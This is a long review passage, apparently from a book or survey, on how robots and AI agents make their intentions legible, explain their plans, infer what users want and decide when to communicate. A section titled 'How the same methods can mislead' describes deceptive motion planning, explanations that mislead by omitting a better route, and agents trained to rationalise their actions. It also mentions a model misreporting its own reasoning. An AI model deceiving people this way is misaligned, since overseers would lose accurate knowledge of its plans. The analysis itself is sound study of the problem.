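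The researchers asked five more people what they had expected HERB to do, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support. These people didn't share a single cost function, which the formula requires.

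In a later experiment, *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people had to act on what they inferred while filling tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup while the participant fetched ingredients from bins of the matching colour, so recognising the robot's target earlier let the participant start earlier. In one of the four orders, the two possible cups stood close together. Each participant worked with legible motion, predictable motion and "functional" motion, which simply reached the cup without hitting anything.

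When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. When the cups were far apart, there was no difference, because a direct reach was already clear enough. Functional motion did much worse than either, and one participant said the robot had "tricked me". But the researchers had generated several functional paths and picked the least legible, so this result is close to the worst case for functional motion.

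Legible motion saved time at the start, but on average people did not finish the order significantly sooner than with predictable motion, because some who had guessed correctly hesitated or looked back at the robot to make sure. They might have stopped checking after a few days of working with it, but nobody measured that. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion overall.

Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as closer to what they expected, even though the robot had moved predictably in the practice round. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people were rationalising, and that motion came to seem natural because it was easy to work with. They showed videos to 16 other people who had nothing to infer, and these people chose the predictable path as the expected one about 70% of the time. Asking users whether an agent "behaves as expected" may therefore measure how easy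 the agent is to work with.

### Why exaggeration eventually confuses people

The legibility formula sets no limit on exaggeration. If the hand in the cup example first swung 15 cm to the right, its path would be 11 cm longer than necessary, and the modelled observer would be 99.6% sure of the goal. A real observer might think that the robot was broken or had some other goal. The modelled observer can't reach either conclusion, because it only compares the goals on its list. The extra length of a detour counts equally against each of those goals, so it cancels out in the comparison.

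Dragan and Srinivasa therefore put a ceiling β on the cost of the path, so that the robot makes its motion as legible as possible while C[ξ] ≤ β. They tested seven ceilings with 297 people who watched the dot. Legibility rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off. It did not fall significantly even at 320, although they had predicted that it would fall at high values.

The confusion appeared only when 90 other people watched the video up to the halfway point and guessed where the dot was going. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident than those who saw the path for β = 40, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. The evidence that extra exaggeration doesn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does harm. The right limit on exaggeration also depends on the robot and the scene, so the value of 40 applies only to this experiment.

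People can also learn a robot's habits. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa found that people got better at predicting a robot's motion after watching it, but how much they improved depended on how natural the motion was.

### Correcting what the person believes

A bent path helps someone who only needs to know the agent's goal. Often the person also misunderstands the situation or what the agent can do, and then even a perfect plan looks odd. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives. Someone who doesn't know this will think these steps are pointless, and if she is steering the robot, she may skip them and tip it over.

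They describe the agent's model as M^R and the person's as M^H. Each contains a starting situation, a goal, and a list of possible actions with their conditions, effects and costs. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the best plan in that model. The agent needs to explain itself when its plan is the best one in its own model but not in the person's:

C(π, M^R) = C*(M^R), but C(π, M^H) > C*(M^H)

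An explanation E is a set of corrections to the person's model, each of which agrees with the agent's. It is complete if the plan is the best one once she has accepted them:

C(π, M^H + E) = C*(M^H + E)

The agent looks for the smallest complete explanation. It starts from the person's model, tries corrections, and recalculates the best plan after each one until its own plan is the best. This process, called model reconciliation, can be slow. On one toy problem with blocks, the search took 18 seconds when the two models differed in three places and nearly two hours when they differed in ten.

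*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) demonstrates what such an explanation contains. A commander outside a damaged building sends in a robot to photograph something, and follows it on a map drawn before the disaster. She expects it to take the direct corridor, but rubble now blocks that corridor, and the robot prefers another route opened by collapsed walls. It tells her about three changes, which are two new openings and the blocked corridor. If it mentioned only the openings, she would see that its route was possible but not why it had ignored the direct one. The robot would not mention damage elsewhere in the building that has no bearing on its choice.

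The smallest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose someone accepts that Fetch must tuck in its arm before it drives, then learns that it must also crouch. If she doesn't know that tucking in the arm lowers the body too, the plan will seem to be missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues also define a longer kind of explanation that no later correction can invalidate. Here, it would include the facts that driving requires crouching and that tucking in the arm makes the robot crouch.

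### Explaining a plan or choosing the expected one

The robot could avoid most of this talk by doing what the commander expects. Planning researchers call such a plan explicable. In the demonstration it couldn't use the direct corridor at all, but it could take another corridor and clear some rubble on the way. It then had to explain only that the direct corridor was blocked. Chakraborti and colleagues choose between the options by finding the plan and explanation with the lowest value of

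|E| + α × [C(π, M^R) − C*(M^R)]

where |E| is the number of facts to explain, the bracket is the extra cost of the plan, and α sets how much that extra cost matters. With invented times for the two routes, the choice looks like this:

| Route | Facts to explain | Minutes | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through the new openings | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Clearing the rubble | 1 | 16 | 1 + 6α |

The scores are equal when α is one third. If the radio link is poor or the commander is busy, the designer might set α at 0.1, and the robot clears the rubble, with a score of 1.6. If every minute in the building is dangerous and α is 1, clearing the rubble scores 7, so the robot explains the new openings instead.

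The researchers tested this in a game with 27 people, who judged a robot's routes on maps that might be out of date. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts of explanation. A compromise cost 8.5 and needed one fact. Plans that already matched the player's map needed no explanation but cost 16, almost three times as much as the best plans. Players still asked for an explanation of these matching plans about a third of the time, although asking lost them points. They asked far less often than for the other plans, but the reduction in explanation was smaller than the formula assumes.

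*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation - An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a fuller report on the same game, found that most players who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. They could also tell when an explanation showed only that a route was possible, not that it was the best, so the explanations weren't simply persuading people to approve.

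In a separate test, 22 people wrote the explanations themselves by marking corrections on a teammate's map. Most of those not told to be brief passed on every difference between the maps. Those told to use as little information as possible mostly produced the smallest complete explanation. The maps were small, so listing everything was easy, and people explaining a whole building might be more selective.

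A robot's early actions can sometimes explain its later ones. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) describes a heat-sensitive robot that collects valuables from a burning building. If its first move avoids a corridor near the fire, the person watching will probably guess why, so a later detour around the same corridor no longer surprises her. The planner accounts for this change in her expectations.

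### What both methods assume

Both methods need a model of the observer. *SLOT-V* (2022) notes that researchers had hand-built the observer models in the legibility work it reviews, and proposes learning them from data. Modelling the person is harder for explanations, because the agent has to know which facts the person has wrong. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that a robot knows this, since nobody wants to spell out all their beliefs for a machine. Its method avoids an explicit model of the person.

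They also assume that a person finds the best plan in her own model as reliably as the planning software does. The players who wanted explanations of routes that were already the best on their own maps evidently did not find the best plan so reliably. The smallest explanation also need not be the most useful one. There can be several of the same size, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

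The method also assumes that the person is always the one who is mistaken, so every correction goes from the agent to her. Suppose the commander has just heard from an engineer that the floor beneath one of the new openings is about to give way. The robot's model is then the one that needs correcting. Chakraborti and colleagues allow that the person may argue back and change the robot's model, but their algorithm doesn't compute those changes. Even so, the explanation could save the robot, because it names the opening and gives the commander a chance to object. The operators in Mercado's experiment could catch bad plans in the same way.

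### How the same methods can mislead

A robot that can calculate how likely an observer is to guess its goal can also choose the path that makes a correct guess least likely. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, extends her formalism to deception, and *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes how to plan motion that reveals or deliberately hides the goal when there are several observers at once. There can be good reasons to hide a goal, such as keeping an intruder from knowing where a security robot is going. But a person working beside a robot can't tell from its motion whether the software is designed to reveal the goal or hide it.

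The safeguard for explanations is that every correction must agree with the agent's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged that a planner without this rule could deceive people by giving explanations that contradict its own model. They thought white lies were worth studying but noted the ethical concerns.

The rule does not prevent false impressions, because an explanation can mislead by leaving out true facts. In the rescue example, a robot with a low α clears the rubble and tells the commander only that the direct corridor is blocked. This is true, and it makes the robot's route the best one on her corrected map. But the robot's own model contains a better route, which it left out to keep the explanation short. The explanation was meant to settle whether this was the best plan, and she now wrongly believes that it was. The formula allows this because it requires the plan to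 be the best in her corrected model but not in the robot's. The robot could fix this by adding one sentence that says a faster route exists and offers to describe it.

Language models make it easier to produce an explanation that fits what people expect. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) gives a model two statements that seem to contradict each other and asks for an explanation that makes them compatible. The explanation succeeds if a second model then judges that one statement follows from the other. The paper doesn't concern agents, and the task is a reasonable exercise in reasoning about stories. But an agent trained in the same way to explain its own actions would learn to say whatever made them look consistent, whether or not it was true.

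### Language-model agents

Little published work applies either method to agents built on language models. Most research from 2025 and 2026 still concerns robots and planning software. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) extends legibility from the path of a robot arm to plans made of separate steps, which are closer to what a coding agent does. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) combines understandable behaviour with explanations, but for an agent that learns by trial and error. It leaves numerical experiments on the explanations for future work.

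A language model might at least help guess what the person expects. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) asked models to play the observer in a rescue scene. A robot has to bring a commander a medical kit, and it fetches the farther one because the nearer one is too heavy for the commander. The prompt mentions the weights, but the model must judge the plan as somebody who doesn't know them. To answer correctly, it has to set aside a fact it has just read. An agent explaining its work to a user would constantly face the same difficulty, since it has usually read far more about the task than the user has.

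A more basic obstacle is that a language model has no list of facts and rules against which to check its explanations, whereas a planning program can use the model that produced the plan. A language model's reports about its own reasoning can also be wrong, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku incorrectly described how it had added two numbers. The method is more reliable when the mismatch concerns something outside the language model that ordinary software can check. In Robb's case, the smallest correction was a single fact about his settings, that "Allow Always" covered accepting offers, and Meta's software could have confirmed it before the message went out.

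## How a system works out what the person intends

To plan legible motion, a robot models an observer who is guessing its goal. A system uses nearly the same calculation to guess a person's goal.

### Inferring a goal from actions

The system starts with a list of goals the person might have and a probability for each. It also needs a model of how a person with each goal would act. After every action, it multiplies the probability of each goal by the chance that someone with that goal would have done this, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule:

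P(g | u₁ … u_t) = P(g) × P(u₁ | x₁, g) × … × P(u_t | x_t, g) / Z

Here g is a goal, u₁ is the person's first action, x₁ is the situation in which she took it, and Z does the rescaling.

Suppose a woman is using a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of three objects on a table: a canteen on the left, a block straight ahead or a cup on the right. The invented figures below show how likely she is to push the joystick in each direction, depending on which object she wants. To keep the sums short, these chances stay the same wherever the arm is.

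| Push | Wants canteen | Wants block | Wants cup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Forward | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

All three objects start out equally likely. She pushes forward once, then left twice, and the probabilities change like this:

| After | Canteen | Block | Cup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | 29% | 43% | 29% |
| Left | 56% | 33% | 11% |
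| Left again | 78% | 19% | 3% |

A real system needs such figures for every position of the arm. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, obtained them by assuming that people act more or less efficiently:

P(u | x, g) = exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u))

Q_g(x, u) is the cost of making push u and then continuing to goal g, and V_g(x) makes the probabilities of all pushes add up to 1. The model gives a push that sends the arm on a detour a low probability, but never zero, so one slip of the hand doesn't rule out the object the person wants.

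The system must count only the person's pushes as evidence. Suppose the arm moves left by itself because the canteen is now the most likely goal. If the system counted the arm's own movement as another push to the left, the canteen's probability would rise from 78% to 91%, although the woman had done nothing.

### Helping before the goal is certain

Whether 78% is enough to act on depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, as in Horvitz's rule. In many shared-control systems, where a person and a program steer the same robot, the program picks the most likely goal and helps more as that goal becomes more likely. It gives little help early on, when several objects are still likely goals.

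Javdani and colleagues avoided picking a goal. Their system works out how costly each movement would be for every possible goal, then averages the costs according to how likely the goals are:

Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(x, a, u)

where b(g) is the current probability of goal g and a is the movement the robot is considering. At the start, moving forward brings the hand closer to all three objects, so the arm can go forward at once without knowing which one the woman wants. Halfway between two objects, a move towards one is a move away from the other, so the help fades until she gives a clearer sign. The costs also include a penalty for departing from her command.

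Ten people with robotics experience who had never used the system tested the new method. Each used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with the new method and once with an older one that helped only when the hand was near an object. The new method was significantly faster and required significantly less steering.

People could tell that the new method was faster, but they tended to prefer the older one. On a scale from 1 (the older method) to 7 (the new one), the average preference was 2.9. They also felt more in control with the older method. One participant reported becoming a little quicker with the new system but still disliking the feeling that it had a mind of its own. With only ten people, the preference was not statistically significant, and some thought they might come to prefer the new method with practice. But the result surprised the researchers, because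 earlier studies had found that people would give up some control for speed.

People who preferred the older method may have done so because the arm was taking a route they didn't want. Recordings show that they often pushed against the arm's own movements. Even when a system identifies the right object, it can misjudge how the person wants to reach it.

### What the person knows and has already done

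Actions depend on beliefs as well as goals. Suppose a household robot has moved the coffee to another cupboard and put tea in its place. A man who wants coffee and hasn't heard about the change will go to the old cupboard, just as he would if he wanted tea. To avoid concluding that he wants tea, the robot has to consider pairs of goals and beliefs, such as "wants coffee, doesn't know it has moved". The number of pairs grows quickly. With ten goals and five facts that the person may or may not know, there are 320.

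An agent that misjudges what somebody knows may also ask for information the person doesn't have. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated customer who wants to change the boots in a pending order to size 8. She gives her name and ZIP code but can't remember the order number or which email address she used. The agent asks for them sixteen times and never makes the change. After training, the same language model uses her name and ZIP code to look up her account, then finds the order and the boots in her size.

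The training rewarded questions that drew out more of the information a task required. In retail tasks, it more than doubled the agent's success rate and reduced the number of questions the customer had to answer. Judging which question is best is still partly a matter of taste. Two human raters agreed on whether a question addressed something the request had left unsaid for 88% of questions, but they agreed on which of two questions was better for only 68% of pairs.

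A person's attention is harder to infer than their knowledge. LookOut estimated it from the length of an email. Eye-tracking, which researchers used on airline pilots, shows where a person looks but not what they take in. A person's own progress is often easier to detect because it changes files and folders, but a system that doesn't check for it will offer help with finished work, as Gumbo sometimes did.

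### How people check that they were understood

Besides inferring what the other person means, partners in a conversation continually seek and give evidence that they have understood each other. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described this process in 1991 and called it grounding. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Brennan co-wrote, explains that people put only as much effort into grounding as their purpose requires. Air traffic controllers may need to get everything exactly right, while people chatting in a checkout queue need little more than politeness.

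Much of the evidence is so ordinary that people hardly notice it. A listener says "I see", or simply takes the next sensible step. If something is unclear, she asks for clarification with a question such as "Do you mean the blue one?" A follow-up question, such as "Are you happy about the new job?", asks for more and shows that she understood what came before. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) pass on a way to tell these questions apart by putting "OK" in front. "OK, are you happy about it?" sounds natural, but "OK, do you mean the blue one?" sounds odd, so it is probably a clarification. After a misunderstanding, somebody repairs it by saying, for example, "I meant JavaScript, not Python."

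Zeng and colleagues tested grounding with pictures of baskets that have no obvious names. One partner, the director, saw 12 baskets in a set order and described them in a text chat. The other, the matcher, had to find them among 16 and put them in the same order. Each pair repeated this four times with the same baskets. The 89 pairs covered every combination of people and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

When both partners were people, accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points and they used 75 fewer words each round. They had agreed on short names for the baskets and kept using them. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy fell by about 15 points a round. The descriptions shortened about as quickly as they did between people, but repeated fewer words from the previous round, and short names help only if the partner recognises them. The researchers had switched off the model's reasoning to make it reply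 quickly, so it might do better with more time.

### How often language models check

In 2023, Shaikh and colleagues took 300 real conversations in which one person was teaching English, giving emotional support or asking for a donation, and had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each of that person's messages. On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarification, a follow-up question or a simple acknowledgement. In the emotional-support conversations, the people giving support asked follow-up questions in 28% of their messages and the model in 11%. They asked for clarification in 3% of their messages, and the model never did.

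A prompt designed to close this gap raised the model's follow-up questions to 42% of messages, well above the human rate, while clarifications reached only about 1%. Shaikh and colleagues attribute part of the gap to preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers that raters prefer. Their figures for the model Mistral are mixed. In the emotional-support conversations, preference training reduced follow-up questions from 20% to 16% of messages but raised acknowledgements from 12% to 19%.

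*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in logs of conversations between people and chatbots, people asked for clarification three times as often as the models did (6% of turns against 2%) and followed up about sixteen times as often. But users and assistants have different roles, and in a set of conversations where people played the assistant, these human assistants also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns. Those conversations covered somewhat different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models fall short in asking clarifying questions by less than the threefold difference implies.

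Other differences are more reliable. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users had to correct a misunderstanding or reword a request in about 23% of their turns with chatbots and about 7% with human assistants. The models also acknowledged too much in this study, whereas in the 2023 study they acknowledged too little. Different definitions explain at least part of this disagreement. The 2023 study counted only messages that did nothing except acknowledge, while the later one also counted openings such as "I can help you write a story", which repeat the request without showing that the model understood it.

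The 2025 study also collected 1,740 opening messages, some clear and some as vague as "I need to remove a heart", and tested seven models on a portion of them. The models almost always answered the clear messages without asking a question. When a message called for a clarifying or follow-up question, they asked one about 2% of the time. These models are now old, and assistants have since begun to ask more questions.

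A system that asks what a person intends also has to make good use of the answer. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tested how five models respond when a user tries to correct a misunderstanding. Some rarely accepted the correction, even when the user was right, while others were easily persuaded into a mistake.

A good question can also make people too confident in the system's answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences, for instance whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Two of the three answers it gave each person broke one of the stated requirements. Those who had answered questions felt better understood, but they spent less time checking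 and accepted more of the faulty answers unchanged.

They were especially likely to miss an error close to something the assistant had asked about. If the answer respected a buyer's wish to have somebody else install the lock, she was less likely to notice that the installer would come too late. Some of the effect may come from the answers themselves, which fitted people's preferences better after the questions. Either way, people also felt understood about a requirement that the assistant had got wrong.

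### Asking now for something that matters later

An agent that works for the same person for months will need to know things about them that don't matter to its current task. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Now, Use Later*, give the example of a user who avoids crowded or loud events but never mentions it. Her agent could ask what kinds of events she avoids while arranging something else. If it doesn't, it may accept an invitation to a crowded event while she is offline.

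They built a test around 20 invented people with 284 such rules between them. Each agent first helped a person, played by a language model, with about 28 everyday tasks. It could ask about her preferences at any time, but she never volunteered them. Then she went offline, and the agent faced about 14 new tasks, each depending on one of her rules.

The eight models followed the rule in only 15.0–23.7% of these tasks. When the researchers told them the relevant rule, they followed it in 82.5–96.7%, so their main difficulty was finding out what it was. Telling the models that they could ask about lasting preferences made little difference, and six of the eight still hardly ever asked. When instructed to ask one such question in every session, seven complied, but only 6–10% of their questions matched one of the person's rules. No model followed the rule in more than about 32% of tasks without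 being told it.

The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only tasks in which a helpful agent that didn't know the rule would usually do the wrong thing. The figures therefore don't measure how often agents misjudge people in ordinary use, where the obvious choice is often right and people complain when it isn't. They do show that these models were poor at guessing which preferences were worth asking about.

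Questions whose answers never change the current task are also a hard problem for the usual theory of asking. Under the rule that Dong and colleagues tested, a question is worthless if its answer can't change what the agent does next. An agent that follows the rule therefore has to include future tasks when it calculates a question's value, which means estimating what the person will want from it in months to come.

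### Asking for help to see

Sometimes the agent lacks evidence that the person could easily supply. In *ProactiveBench*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 22 image-reading models pictures they could not yet make sense of. An object might be hidden behind blocks, blurred, or only half drawn. In the main version of the test, a model could name the object, admit that it didn't know, or ask for a change, such as moving the blocks. If it asked for something useful, it received a new picture.

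The models named 79.8% of the objects correctly when they saw clear pictures from the start. When they had to ask for a better view first, their average accuracy was more than 60 percentage points lower. For objects behind blocks, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 8.2%. Larger models were not consistently better than small ones.

Some models asked more often than others, but they seem to have been avoiding "I don't know", without working out what would help. When De Min and colleagues replaced the useful requests with useless ones, such as asking to rewind the video when the picture was a sketch, the models that had asked most kept choosing them. A hint that a different view might be useful increased the number of requests, but average accuracy rose only to 25.8%, no better than choosing at random. In 16% of cases, the models kept asking until they ran out of turns.

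Training worked better. A model earned 1 point for naming the object, a reward r for a useful request, and nothing for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p points on average and a useful request earns r, so it should answer only when p is greater than r. With r at 0.75, one small model's score rose from 11.0% to 38.6%, and it improved on kinds of pictures it had not trained on. With r at 1, answering could never earn more than a useful request, and the same model made about 15 requests per picture and rarely gave the right answer.

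Most of the 22 models were small, and none is among the best available now. The test also excluded pictures that the models could often identify at first sight, which left the harder ones. A newer model might score much higher, but the check with useless requests would still be worth running, because counting a model's questions doesn't show whether it can identify what it needs.

### Letting the person edit what the agent works from

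Whether an agent infers what a person intends or asks her, she still has to guess what it has understood. If she writes "forget the first plan", she can't tell whether the agent has stopped using it. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing her the context, which is the earlier messages the agent works from, and letting her change it directly.

The trial system Contextify looks like an ordinary chat with a map beside it. The user can edit or delete each message separately, or switch it off without losing it. She can put a side question on its own branch to keep it from affecting the main discussion. The system can suggest changes, such as starting a new branch when the subject drifts, but they take effect only if she approves them.

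A map like this could also show which instructions had survived compaction, something Summer Yue had no way to see. Users could also make a change of mind explicit by switching off an abandoned plan, knowing that the model would no longer receive it. But the map shows only what goes into the model, and the model can still misread a clear message. People may also not want to do the work of keeping the map tidy, since the agent was supposed to save them work.

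### When people don't fit the model

Bayesian inference usually treats the goal as fixed, so old evidence slows it down when a person changes her mind. Suppose the woman with the joystick has pushed forward once and left twice, then decides that she wants the cup. After she pushes right twice, each of the three objects has a probability of about a third. The cup takes a clear lead, at 63%, only after a third push. If she had pushed left ten times first, the system would have taken much longer to detect the change. A designer can allow for a small chance that the goal changes at each step, but the system's estimates will then be less certain for people who haven't changed their minds.

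Lasting preferences change too. Wu and colleagues gave each invented person fixed rules, but they acknowledge that real preferences can depend on the situation or conflict with each other. The user who avoids crowded events may still want to go to her sister's wedding.

Habits cause a different error, because the model treats every action as serving one of the goals on its list. If the woman's hand naturally pulls the joystick a little to the left, the system will keep counting that pull as evidence that she wants the canteen. Javdani and colleagues suggest fitting the model to each user, which could correct for this.

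The model assumes that people steer as if nobody were helping, but people adapt to the help they get. One person who liked the new system let the arm do most of the work and never pushed forward, because it always went forward by itself. This was sensible, but it gave the system less evidence about what the person wanted. The people who fought the arm gave the system more evidence, but a push against the arm's movement may mean "not that way", and the system can interpret it only as a sign of which object the person wants.

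### What the system has to watch

A system that takes input only from a joystick learns little about the user beyond how she wants the robot arm to move. It may need to record her screen, files or eye movements to find out what she knows, where she is looking and what she has already done. It has to keep those records for longer if it is to adapt to her habits.

Asking is less intrusive than watching in one respect, because the person can refuse to answer. But Shaikh and colleagues warned in 2025 that an agent's questions may lead people to unintentionally reveal sensitive information. Wu and colleagues add that an agent trained to learn preferences in advance could ask intrusive questions and keep the answers longer than people expect. They recommend letting users update and delete what it has stored. Neither study measured how much questioning or watching people would accept, so designers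 have little evidence for where to set limits.

It would help if an agent collected a user's preference without the reason for it. A user who avoids crowds may do so because of an anxiety disorder, and an agent that worked this out from her messages would hold medical information it didn't need. It could instead ask whether to decline crowded events and store only her answer.

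## How much the two parties should communicate

An agent that reports every change, explains every plan and asks about every preference could keep its partner too busy reading to do anything else. Each message takes time to write, and the recipient then has to notice it, understand it and decide what to do. Under the theory of joint commitment, partners must tell each other certain things, but the theory doesn't account for the effort of communicating. Milind Tambe, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, had to account for that effort when he implemented the theory in working software.

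### Helicopters that waited for each other

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes programs that piloted simulated helicopters in military training exercises. Each pilot was a separate program with its own view of the battlefield. At first, the developers wrote a specific instruction for each occasion when the pilots had to coordinate. For example, a scout had to report back after checking the place from which the company would attack. This worked for two or three helicopters, but larger teams on more complicated missions kept failing in ways nobody had foreseen.

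In one exercise, the scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, only the scout survived the journey, but it still scouted the position and then waited for the other helicopters. One commander broke off a battle and flew home without its company. Another pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle on the route but told nobody, so the company planned a long detour to avoid it.

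The developers could fix each failure only after they had seen it. Tambe's replacement, STEAM, gave every pilot the same general rules, taken mainly from joint intentions theory. The pilots began a joint task only after their leader had proposed it and all the others had confirmed. From then on they had a duty to inform, so a commander could no longer fly home without telling its company. STEAM also kept track of which roles a task depended on. If the scout crashed and nobody could replace it, the company concluded that the mission had failed and flew home.

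The attack missions contained 17 kinds of joint task, and starting or ending each one could require several messages. These messages put a heavy load on the system, and radio messages are also risky in hostile territory. But nobody has to announce a landmark that all the pilots can see, just as two people watching the same download don't have to tell each other that it has finished.

### The price of a message

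Suppose a pilot learns something that ends a joint task. Tambe writes τ for the probability that its teammates don't already know, C_mt for the cost of the miscoordination that would follow if they don't, and C_c for the cost of the message. B is the benefit of ending the task properly. All of these are costs and benefits to the whole team, not just to the sender. The expected utilities are

EU(send) = B − C_c

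EU(stay silent) = B − τ × C_mt

so the pilot should send the message if

τ × C_mt > C_c

In these invented examples, a message costs 2:

| What the pilot has learned | τ | C_mt | τ × C_mt | Send? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| We have reached a landmark (clear weather) | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | No |
| We have reached a landmark (poor visibility) | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| There is an enemy tank ahead (clear weather) | 0.05 | 200 | 10 | Yes |

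The pilot reports the tank even though the others have probably seen it too, because the consequences would be so bad if they hadn't. STEAM itself used rough values of low, medium and high for these comparisons.

Sometimes the pilot isn't sure that what it has seen matters. Tambe adds δ, the probability that it really does threaten the task, and C_n, the nuisance of calling off a task for nothing. The pilot should then call off the task only if

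δ × τ × C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) × C_n

Suppose a distant tank has a 30% chance of being a threat, τ is 0.5, C_mt is 100 and C_n is 30. Silence has an expected cost of 15, and calling off the route has an expected cost of 2 + 21, or 23. STEAM also let the pilot warn the others of a possible threat, which causes no nuisance but is less useful than a definite message. If being less useful adds a cost of 5, a warning has an expected cost of 2 + 5, or 7, and is the best choice.

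Tambe compared three teams of four helicopters under six sets of conditions, such as poor visibility or greater drawbacks to sending messages. A team that followed the rule completed its mission in all six. A team that always communicated did too, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six helicopters, the simulation of that team ran slower than real time on Tambe's workstation. A third team, which sent messages only when miscoordination would be very harmful, got stuck on the way to the battle because it had held back a message of medium importance.

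In a separate set of transport missions, the near-silent team did well with only one or two messages. When Tambe changed the scenario so that the transport helicopters arrived late at the meeting point, that team went wrong, while the team that followed the rule adapted. A team that communicates little may therefore look efficient until something unexpected happens.

The rule is harder to apply when one partner is a person. STEAM estimated τ by assuming that pilots in the same place could all perceive the same things. An agent that has just read a long contract for someone can't assume that she has read it too. If it does, it will set τ too low and stay silent about a clause she has never seen.

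Tambe's basic calculation also assumes that sending a message informs everyone, but people often miss or misread messages. If a message gets through only with probability r, the pilot should send it only if r × τ × C_mt > C_c. With r at 0.3, the landmark report in poor visibility is worth 1.5, which is less than C_c. A sender may then do better by making messages easier to notice than by sending more of them.

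### Telling people before they ask

A teammate who anticipates what someone needs to know can send it in one message, so the other person doesn't have to ask and wait for an answer. *Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication* (Butchibabu et al., 2016) reviews several studies in which teams that worked this way did better, particularly under time pressure. On the podcast MINDWORKS, the human-factors researcher Nancy Cooke connected this skill with knowing what everybody else on the team is doing.

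Researchers use the anticipation ratio to compare how much information a team offers with how much it asks for. Butchibabu and colleagues describe the ratio as a team's total communications divided by its requests, and they take a value above 1 to mean that the team offers more information than it asks for. That interpretation works only if the total excludes requests, since otherwise no team could score below 1. A team that offers 30 pieces of information and makes 10 requests would then have a ratio of 3.

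The ratio doesn't show which information is worth offering. To find out, Butchibabu and colleagues had 13 teams of four people collect coloured blocks from nine rooms in a simulation. Players couldn't see where their teammates were or which blocks were in other rooms, and they could communicate only through ready-made messages. The researchers distinguished messages about a player's next goal from updates on what had just happened. On the hardest task, which required six blocks in a jumbled order of colours, the five fastest teams favoured messages about goals more than the five slowest did.

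This fits an earlier experiment in which simulated agents that shared their intentions did better than those that shared facts about the world. A message about a goal gives teammates time to choose a different one, whereas an update may arrive after two players have gone for the same block. But the teams chose their own way of communicating, so players who had a good plan may have had more goals to announce.

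It is not certain that too many messages harm a team's performance. *Coordination, Overload and Team Performance* (Lerch, Cadiz and colleagues, 1998) found that the amount and content of communication in management teams predicted both how well they coordinated and how overloaded they were. Coordination predicted success, but overload did not. *Quality Beats Quantity in Team Communications*, a research summary from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that better communication went with better performance in teams that met face to face or already knew each other, but not in virtual or unfamiliar teams. A person and an agent who have just started working together through a chat window are closer to the second kind of team.

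### A drone crew with a software pilot

Software can do its own job and still be poor at telling others what they need to know. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared 30 crews of three that flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. Using text chat, the navigator told the pilot about the next target, the pilot and photographer agreed on a speed and altitude, and the photographer told the others when the picture was good. Ten crews had a software pilot and ten had an inexperienced human pilot. In the other ten, the pilot was an experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments.

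The software pilot was a model of human thinking from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, with 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It predated language-model agents and had trouble with the ways people naturally write. The researchers therefore told the navigator to write "The airspeed restriction is from 50 to 200" rather than shorthand such as "A=50-200". This made messages to the pilot more reliable but slower to write.

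The project's final report, Cooke, Demir and McNeese's *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (2016), gives these averages for the crews, which each flew five 40-minute missions:

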